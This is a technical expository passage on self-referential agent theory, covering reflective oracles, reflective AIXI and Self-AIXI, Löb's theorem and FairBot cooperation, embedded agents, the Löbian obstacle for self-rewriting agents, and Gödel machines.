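An oracle can be described by a table that lists, for every question, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The table determines how likely each program that uses the oracle is to output 1, and these probabilities determine which answers are correct. An oracle is reflective if its table is correct for the behaviour it produces, which makes the table a fixed point.

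For the contrarian alone, the table has a single entry x. When x is below ½ the correct entry is 1, and when x is above ½ it is 0. If the oracle always had to give a definite answer, the correct entry would jump from 1 to 0 without ever equaling x, so there would be no fixed point. But the oracle may answer at random when the contrarian's probability is exactly ½, so at x = ½ every entry from 0 to 1 is correct, including ½ itself, which makes ½ the fixed point.

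Wyeth and colleagues prove that a fixed point exists for all questions at once, using Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions. The theorem applies because there is always at least one correct table, any weighted average of two correct tables is correct, and any limit of correct tables is correct.

The proof avoids running programs that never stop by adding a second table, which gives an output probability for every program at every point in its run. At a coin flip, this probability must be the average of the probabilities at the two points that can follow. At a question to the oracle, the average must be weighted by the probabilities of the two answers. If a program runs forever, many values satisfy these conditions, so there is more than one way to complete the oracle's probabilities.

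The proof shows that a consistent table exists but does not provide a way to find it.

### AIXI among its own hypotheses

An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle one question. Fallenstein and colleagues scale the actions' values, V₀ and V₁, to lie between 0 and 1 and construct a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₀ + 1) / 2. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½ and takes the action the oracle returns.

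In the toy problem from the first section, going right is worth 1.3 over two cycles and going left is worth 1.2. Dividing by 2 gives 0.65 and 0.6, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.525. Because this is above ½, the oracle answers 1 and the agent goes right. If the values were equal, the probability would be exactly ½ and the oracle could choose either action. The agent therefore never has to establish that two actions are tied, a requirement that is one reason AIXI is so hard to compute.

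An ordinary oracle, which always gives the same answer to the same question, would not bring AIXI into its own hypothesis class. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the best mixture over all hypotheses that use such an oracle is harder to compute than the hypotheses themselves. A more powerful oracle can compute that mixture, but it also allows new hypotheses, and it cannot compute the best mixture over those.

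Reflective oracles end this escalation. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used them to define variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider the class of all environments that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can generate, after the oracle has completed their probabilities. They show that the universal mixture over this class, once completed, is itself in the class. They also prove that every environment in the class has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can compute, a result the 2015 work had stated without proof.

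These results mean that a program with the oracle can compute the policy of reflective AIXI, the agent that plans with this mixture. A reflective AIXI's hypotheses therefore include environments that contain another reflective AIXI, whereas ordinary AIXI cannot represent a world that contains a copy of itself. The policy may choose randomly between tied actions. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but a program with the oracle typically cannot compute them.

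The proof still uses expectimax to compute action values, down to a depth beyond which the remaining rewards hardly matter. The oracle removes the need to simulate other agents, but it does not shrink the planning tree.

### Players that predict each other

In game theory, a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give a positive probability to the policies that the other players actually follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if players in a repeated game have such beliefs and act optimally given their beliefs, they eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. But the class of policies that the beliefs cover must include the policies that are optimal for those beliefs, and for a long time theorists could achieve this only in small examples.

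Leike and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the class contains only policies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then always defect. The best response to any mixture of these policies is also in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be outside the enlarged class.

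Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They complete the solution by explicitly defining a class of policies that contains every policy a program with the oracle can compute. They then construct a mixture ζ that also belongs to the class. For each policy in the class, ζ gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the policy gives it.

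To predict the next action, ζ must divide by the probability it gave to the past actions. When the weights need not add up to 1, as in AIXI's mixture, a program can only approximate that probability from below. The estimate may still grow, which would shrink the quotient, so a program cannot safely use the result. Wyeth and colleagues therefore write a program that obtains its own source code by Kleene's theorem and queries the oracle for the probability that its completed distribution gave to the past actions. The program queries only about earlier cycles and never runs itself.

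Players that use ζ to predict each other satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so in a known repeated game they approach a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, this means players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads about half the time.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had given a reason to doubt such results. A rational player randomizes only when two actions have exactly the same value, and exact ties almost never occur if we change the rewards by tiny random amounts. Wyeth and colleagues reply that this argument does not apply here, because the players' mixtures include many programs that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle completes their probabilities in whatever way makes the two actions' values exactly equal. The setting also rules out rewards with arbitrary random digits, because the class contains only countably many environments.

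A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one matching-pennies player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The second could also win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. Neither changes its policy, because each has a dogmatic prior against leaving it.

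Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for some time, and then draws again. If all players do this, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the players do not initially know that other players exist.

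### Self-AIXI among its own policies

Self-AIXI needs a policy class that contains its own policy, and the policies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute form one.

Theorem 30 of Wyeth and colleagues uses this class for the agent's self-model. The environments can come from any class with a dominant mixture ξ whose predictions an ordinary program can compute to any desired precision. The agent can then use the oracle to estimate ζ's predictions, and therefore the value of each action. It compares the actions by asking the oracle questions of the kind described above, and takes the best one. This procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so the resulting policy is in the self-model class, and ζ gives it a positive weight.

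The theorem does not let the agent consider every computable environment, because a mixture needs a list of its hypotheses and no program can list exactly the environments whose probabilities are computable. Theorem 31 removes this limit by letting the environments use the same oracle as the policies. One can list all programs with access to the oracle, and the oracle completes any that fail to halt. The resulting class includes all computable environments and environments that contain agents like Self-AIXI.

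Both theorems show that the agent can have correct beliefs about itself, but not that it will behave well. They leave open the "sensible off-policy" condition, which is meant to rule out cases like the agent that never enters the second room.

### A search that settles without announcing it

The fixed-point proof does not tell us how to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues give an algorithm whose answers converge to one. It works in stages:

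1. It puts all possible questions in a list.
2. At stage k, it considers tables that answer the first k questions. Each entry is the probability of answering 1, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k).
3. It tests a table by running the programs in these questions for k steps each, over all possible coin flips, with answers from the table. If a program takes longer or asks a question that is not yet in the table, the test counts it as having no output. The test also lowers the probability of each answer slightly to allow for rounding. The results are therefore lower bounds on the probabilities of outputs 0 and 1.
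4. It rejects the table if these bounds already contradict an answer. For example, if a program outputs 1 with a probability of at least 0.6, the table must answer 1 to the question of whether that probability exceeds ½.
5. It extends a table that passes by adding the next question. The earlier entries may change only by up to 2^(−k−1).
6. If no extension passes, it goes back to an earlier stage and tries another table.

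If the search starts with a table that always answers 1 to the contrarian's question, the table passes at first because the test stops the contrarian before it has output anything. Once the test allows enough steps, the contrarian outputs 0 nearly every time, so the answer is wrong. Small changes to the entry cannot fix this, so the search must backtrack and discard everything it built on that answer.

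A reflective oracle exists, so some series of tables passes every test. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search can return to that stage only finitely many times, and its table eventually stops changing. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to programs with more than two possible outputs. The policies of reflective AIXI and of the Self-AIXI agent in Theorem 31 are therefore limit-computable.

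The number of tables at stage k is (2^k + 1)^k, which is 729 for three questions and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for ten. The search does not have to examine all of them, but it may have to return to a very early stage after running for a very long time.

We also can't tell when an answer has become final. If a program could calculate a time by which each answer had settled, a contrarian could run the search until then, read the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite with certainty. No oracle can answer consistently about such a program, so no program can calculate such a time for every question. Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a reflective oracle cannot reveal which programs halt. If it could, the contrarian could find out when the search settles.

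An agent can use the current table at any time, but a later stage may change the answer it acted on. So the algorithm gives no guarantee to an agent with a fixed time limit, such as AIXItl's t.

Wyeth and Hutter still consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. It can learn about a world that contains its own actions, and it has better computability results than any shown for exact AIXI. They think its main limitation is its unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. An agent that already has unlimited computation gains nothing from faster hardware.

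Another difficulty is that all agents must use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers want to keep to the same side of the road. One reflective oracle can have both keep left, and another can have both keep right. If the drivers use different oracles, each will be certain, wrongly, that the other will choose the same side. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for separate players in the real world. They think the assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that models both itself and its environment. The environment does not have to use the oracle, as long as it belongs to the class.

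### A finite list of questions

Limiting the questions a reflective oracle must answer makes it computable. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this for any finite list of questions, provided that the programs in those questions query the oracle only about questions on the list and make at most B queries per run. They turn the list into a game in which any Nash equilibrium gives a consistent set of answers.

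The game has one main player for each question. If this player chooses 0, it receives the threshold p. If it chooses 1, it receives on average the probability that the program outputs 1. It therefore prefers the correct answer, and is willing to randomize when the two amounts are equal. The player's probability of choosing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of answering 1 to that question.

A program may query the oracle with the same question several times and needs an independent answer each time, so the game adds B copies of each main player, where B is the maximum number of calls per program. Each copy plays a version of matching pennies against its own added opponent, which forces the copy, in equilibrium, to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. With n questions, the game has n · (2B + 1) players. The contrarian's single question needs three players, while 100 questions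 with up to ten calls per program need 2,100.

Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can then find the oracle, but no known algorithm does this quickly for all games. Setting up the game also takes time, because it requires working out what each program does for every possible series of answers. A program that makes ten calls can receive 1,024 different series, even if it flips no coins of its own. The limits apply only to the questions, not to how long a program runs between them.

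The agent also loses the universal hypothesis class. This oracle answers 0 to every question about a program outside the list, so those answers carry no information. One could include all programs of a given length, but with l = 20, one question about each of the roughly one million programs, and ten calls per program, the game would need about 22 million players. The size of the game then contains the same factor 2^l as AIXItl.

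### The agent as part of the universe it predicts

Self-AIXI has separate models of itself and its environment, even if both use the same oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) describes agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as Joint AIXI's hypotheses do. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a predictor, the reflective universal inductor, whose hypothesis class contains all computable universes and satisfies the grain-of-truth condition for the agents built on it.

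An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives 0. If the agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability 0.9, its expected reward is 0.9 · 3 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 5 = 1.4 for defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own would defect, because defecting yields more whatever the copy does.

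The agent can reach such beliefs without a special assumption, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description and therefore more weight. The paper proves that, under a prior favouring short programs, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

Its main result about behaviour is that agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria". In these equilibria, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, if two agents always cooperate, neither finds out whether the other would have defected along with it.

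Joint AIXI, which also predicts actions and percepts together, can fail to learn even the rule that every percept copies the action. Kusum proves that a reflective predictor avoids this problem. Her proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule when predicting percepts and uses the predictor's own forecasts for everything else. This hypothesis could lie outside the class used by ordinary Solomonoff induction, but with a reflective oracle the class includes it, so the predictor can never do much worse than the hypothesis.

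Suppose the description of the copying rule and the constant in Kusum's theorem together come to 100 bits. The predictor then loses at most 100 bits in total compared with a hypothesis that always predicts the copy correctly. Each time it gives the correct copy a probability of ½ or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times, whatever the agent does.

The result also covers rules that involve chance. Whether the same holds for Joint AIXI with normalized predictions remains open. In the toy problem, going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. If the agent goes left infinitely often, the reflective predictor's probability for this reward converges to 0.6 with probability 1, even if no program could produce the agent's actions. The theorem does not cover actions the agent stops taking.

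Kusum also shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. For example, if it keeps predicting a 1 with probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, the proportion of 1s after those predictions eventually comes close to that range. Predictions near the ends of the range count for less. But this average combines actions and percepts, so errors in the agent's predictions of itself could cancel errors in its predictions of the world.

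*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests its agents as a theoretical model for practical AI agents built on foundation models, which are large networks trained to predict sequences. Like the paper's agents, these networks predict actions and percepts together. Developers usually use such a network as an initial policy and improve it by reinforcement learning on past experience. The paper argues that agents should instead use the network's predictions to plan for a future in which they and other agents will have changed. But a trained network has no reflective oracle, so the proof that the paper's agents can predict each other consistently does not extend to it.

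## Proving things about oneself instead of simulating oneself

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs without running them, but nobody can build one. An ordinary computer can answer some of the same questions by finding proofs. For example, a short proof might show that a program never outputs a negative number, even if each output takes years to compute. AIXItl admits a program p only after finding a proof of VA(p), the property that the value p reports for itself never exceeds its true value.

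### A bound on a world that is too slow to run

Hutter remarks that a candidate can use proofs to base its claim on an environment program that is too slow to run. Some of these slow environments contain AIXItl itself. AIXItl is an ordinary program, so a computable environment that contains a copy of it has positive weight in ξ.

Suppose such a copy takes a billion steps to choose between left and right, and a candidate has only a thousand steps per cycle. The candidate receives 0.6 for going left if the copy also goes left, and 0.8 if the copy goes right. It can claim 0.6, multiplied by the weight of this world, without knowing what the copy will do. To claim 0.8, it needs a proof that the copy goes right. Such a proof might be much shorter than the copy's calculation. For example, it could show from the code of every program the copy has admitted that the program would go right in this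 situation. The copy would then go right whichever program had the highest claim.

The candidate can output the number without finding this proof during the cycle, because AIXItl searches for a proof of VA(p) during setup, before the first cycle. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with the product of two large primes. Finding the primes takes extremely long, but a program that contains them can decrypt messages quickly. In theory AIXItl could find them once, during setup, although Hutter says no practical setup time would be enough.

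### Could AIXItl prove its own validity?

AIXItl can overrate itself when it switches between candidates, so no sound logic can prove that it never does. Suppose we repair this by applying the time limit before looking for proofs and admitting only programs proven to meet the stronger condition described earlier, which makes switching harmless. The repaired AIXItl never overrates itself, because the logic is sound, so every admitted program meets the condition.

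AIXItl's logic cannot carry out this argument, because it cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ stand for the statement that φ has a proof in the logic. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains, if the logic proves "□φ implies φ", then it already proves φ. The proof goes like this:

1. A construction similar to the one that gives a program its own text yields a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ".
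2. Suppose the logic proves "□φ implies φ". Within the logic, assume for the moment that ψ has a proof.
3. Then "if ψ has a proof, then φ" has a proof too, because it is equivalent to ψ. The statement "ψ has a proof" also has one, since checking a proof is a finite calculation. Together they give a proof of φ.
4. By the supposition in step 2, φ follows.
5. The logic has now proved "if ψ has a proof, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So ψ has a proof, and therefore φ follows without any assumption.

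If φ is the statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a logic that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. A logic that could prove the seemingly safe statement "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true" would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

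For AIXItl, φ could be the statement that a given program meets the condition for admission. If the logic could prove, for every program, that this statement is true if provable, it would prove the statement for every program, including the one in the earlier table that claims a value of 2.0 but has a true value of 1.0. A stronger logic can prove that the original one is sound, so a larger AIXItl with a stronger logic could admit the repaired agent. The larger agent would have the same difficulty with itself.

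### What a limit on proof length changes

AIXItl accepts only proofs of up to l_P bits, so it needs a soundness guarantee only for proofs that short. For any given l_P, one can prove this within the logic by listing every string of l_P bits, checking which ones are proofs, and repeating those proofs to show that the admitted programs meet the condition. With l_P = 100, the list has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries. Even at one bit per entry, the resulting proof would be about 10²⁸ times too long for AIXItl to accept. Raising l_P widens the gap, because the list doubles with each additional bit.

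A different agent could store the admitted programs instead of searching for them. If there were 50, each with a proof of 100 bits, a proof about the whole agent would need at most 5,000 bits plus a short argument about choosing the highest claim. This proof would not have to cover the soundness of any proof search. But the agent would be longer and slower than the candidates it stores, so only a larger AIXItl could admit it.

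A related task is to prove, within a logical system, that no proof of up to n symbols in that system leads to a contradiction. Logicians have found shorter ways to do this than listing. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), proofs of length polynomial in n are enough for Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for whole numbers) and for ordinary set theory. For some proof systems, the proofs must also have at least about n / log² n symbols. For n = 10¹², that is roughly 600 million symbols, up to a constant factor, although n itself has only 40 binary digits.

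No single short proof can cover all lengths. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that substituting any particular n into such a proof would prove that case in about log n symbols, which would contradict the lower bound. These results do not determine how long a proof AIXItl would need. Consistency isn't enough for AIXItl, because a consistent logic can still prove a false statement about a program's value.

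Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement that depends on the length limit k. If the logic can prove, for all k at once, that p(k) is true whenever p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then it can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. Limiting proof length therefore does not by itself avoid Löb's theorem.

### Predicting a copy by proof

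Löb's theorem also makes some useful predictions possible. Suppose two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. A bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. If they simulated each other instead, each simulation would start another, and neither would finish. The proof searches seem to face the same problem, since each program seems to need to know first that the other will cooperate. Critch reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked gave the right answer with a valid argument.

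The two programs cooperate if k is large enough. Let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs will find the proof they need and cooperate. The logic can prove this from their code, and the limited version of Löb's theorem then yields a proof of φ. That proof uses the rule each program follows, without going through the program's search step by step.

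Nobody has calculated how large k must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem. He also notes that one condition in Critch's argument still has to be established for a specific proof system. Critch also assumes that the logic can verify a proof of length n with a further proof of length proportional to n. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem that gives a polynomial bound, which is enough for the argument.

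Levine also describes programs that end the regress without any proofs. Each program simulates its opponent but, with a small probability, acts without simulating. If that probability is 0.1 at every level, a chain of simulations has an average length of 10.

FairBot's method works because its code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. AIXItl has no such rule, since a proof that it will go left does not raise the value claimed by any program that goes left.

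### Choosing the best program from outside

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), avoid asking the agent to reason about itself. They treat it as part of the environment, which runs its code and can change or destroy it. The agent's state πₜ includes its program and memory at time t, and ρ gives the probability of each next state. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value:

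π\* = argmax V(π₁), over all programs π₁ of at most l bits

V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) · (γₜ₊₁ · u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁)), summed over all possible states πₜ₊₁

Here u is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ determine how much each time step counts. The formula contains a single maximum, over initial programs. It has no time limit t because the environment determines how fast the agent runs. The length limit applies only to the initial program.

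Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, in which the agent is a pattern of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as one part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. Patterns moving in from outside may destroy it. Suppose one program survives each step with probability 0.9. Another spends the first step rebuilding itself, which it survives with probability 0.8, and then survives each later step with probability 0.99. Over ten steps, the heart lasts an average of 5.9 steps under the first program and 7.6 under the second, so the formula ranks the second higher, whether or not either program has any representation of itself.

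This definition also handles Soares's Precommitment game, in which Omega inspects Rob's registers. The best initial program is one that Omega accepts and that collects the $100. But no program can be best in every environment because, as Orseau and Ring note, for every agent there is an environment that gives that agent nothing and all others the full reward.

Orseau and Ring say that their approach circumvents self-reference because the best program will deal with it as far as is useful. This leaves the difficulty to whoever chooses the program. A direct search would have to compare up to 2^l initial programs, each over the whole future of the world. It would also need ρ, a description of our universe, and they acknowledge that we have very little insight into ρ.

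### Approving one's own successor

An agent that considers rewriting itself has to make a similar choice about its own code. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), study a simplified agent that makes one observation and takes one action, which may also determine the code it runs next. The agent takes a default action unless a separate program, the suggester, proposes another action with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's.

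Suppose the proposal is to install a successor of the same design. Its expected utility is

EU(rewrite) = P(breakdown) · U(breakdown) + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)), summed over the successor's possible observations o′

A breakdown means the successor no longer just observes and acts, for instance because something has damaged it. EU′(o′, π′(o′)) is the expected utility of the action the successor takes after observing o′. Suppose a breakdown has probability 0.1 and utility 0.2, and the successor's default action always has an expected utility of 0.5. A successor that only took default actions would have an expected utility of 0.1 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.47. If the present agent's default action has an expected utility of 0.45, the rewrite looks safe, because the successor will depart from its default only with a proof that the alternative is at least as good. The agent can conclude this without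 predicting what the successor will do.

To turn this reasoning into a proof, however, the agent must prove that the successor's proofs are sound. If both use the same logic, Löb's theorem implies that a logic able to prove this would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, whether or not that is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves.

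Adding the missing step as an axiom leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete this argument, so it takes its default action and presses the button. But the same limitation prevents it from approving harmless rewrites.

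One partial solution starts with ordinary set theory as T₀ and adds axioms so that T₁ proves T₀ sound, T₂ proves T₁ sound, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can install a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't justify another rewrite.

Fallenstein found a more promising sequence of theories, which is infinite. Each theory is sound and proves that the next one is sound for statements that something holds at every time, provided a finite calculation can check any given time. "The agent never destroys the world" can have this form in a computable environment. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not, because no finite wait can refute it.

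To use this sequence, the agent must express comparisons of expected utility in the restricted form. Fallenstein and Soares do this by assuming the highest possible utility for every time step not yet checked. Suppose the first two time steps have weights of ½ and ¼, and the remaining weights add up to ¼. If a rewrite has earned a weighted total of 0.5 after two steps, it can earn at most 0.75 in all. If the default action has already earned 0.8, the rewrite cannot be at least as good. Saying that a rewrite is at least as good is therefore equivalent to saying that no such finite calculation ever rules this out. An agent can then approve rewrites indefinitely, provided it can compute the weights and expected utilities exactly.

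Other work changes the agent's logic more radically. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and proposes two logics that avoid this. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would preserve their design. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system allowed almost the same procrastination paradox.

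### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that rewrites its own code. It starts with an ordinary policy, which could be AIXItl, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and what its designers know about the environment. The machine switches to a new program only when it has proved that switching now has higher utility than keeping its current code and continuing the search.

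Keeping the present code includes the chance of finding an even better program later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, every switch is globally optimal, meaning it has higher utility than waiting for an alternative.

The machine can combine proof with execution, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find its output. A special instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds its contents to the current proof as a theorem. The memory might change while the instruction runs, so the theorem includes the time at which the memory had those contents. In Schmidhuber's example, the instruction starts at step 7,770,000 and the theorem gives the contents at step 7,775,555.

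AIXItl checks every string up to the length of the proof, while the Gödel machine tries short programs that generate proofs. If a 40-bit program can produce a million-bit proof in a million steps, the Gödel machine's search takes around 2⁴⁰ · 10⁶, or about 10¹⁸, steps. That would take 35 years at a billion steps a second, whereas AIXItl would have to check 2^1,000,000 strings.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle also affects Gödel machines. A machine can't prove that a successor with the same logic is sound. It also can't rule out that its own logic is inconsistent, in which case the unchanged machine might accept a false proof and happen to install an optimal program. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than making no change.

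This argument doesn't cover every rewrite, because a machine can lose rewards by waiting. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine runs AIXItl's long setup phase when it could earn the highest reward by pressing a lever in every cycle. Even if the unchanged machine later found an optimal program, it could not recover the rewards it had missed. The machine can therefore prove that it should start pressing the lever without assuming that its logic is consistent. The argument is a more serious problem for a rewrite that keeps the proof search, because the benefit of that rewrite depends on what the new version will prove.

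### Would a finite universe avoid the problem?

Hibbard suggests that agents in our universe do not need Peano arithmetic, and so need not face Löb's theorem. He cites an estimate that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits. If so, it has finitely many possible states, programs and policies, so a statement about all programs can be replaced by one long statement that mentions each program separately. The resulting logic is consistent and complete, and a finite calculation can decide any statement in it.

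However, the calculation may not fit into the universe. A 399-bit program is only as long as about 50 letters of ordinary text, but there are 2³⁹⁹ such programs, which is more than 10¹²⁰, so the universe could not store even one bit for each. Hibbard also points out that one can always decide whether a program with finite memory will halt. A deterministic program with 100 bits of memory must halt or repeat an earlier state within 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but at a billion steps a second this could take 40 trillion years.

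An agent could shorten its proofs by reasoning about all numbers at once instead of listing cases, but if it uses Peano arithmetic to do so, Löb's theorem applies again. Hibbard's reply shows that a finite agent does not face undecidable questions in principle, but his method of deciding them takes even more computation than AIXItl's proof search. He considers inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed more serious problems. His own self-modeling agent learns from its past returns instead of proving things about future ones.
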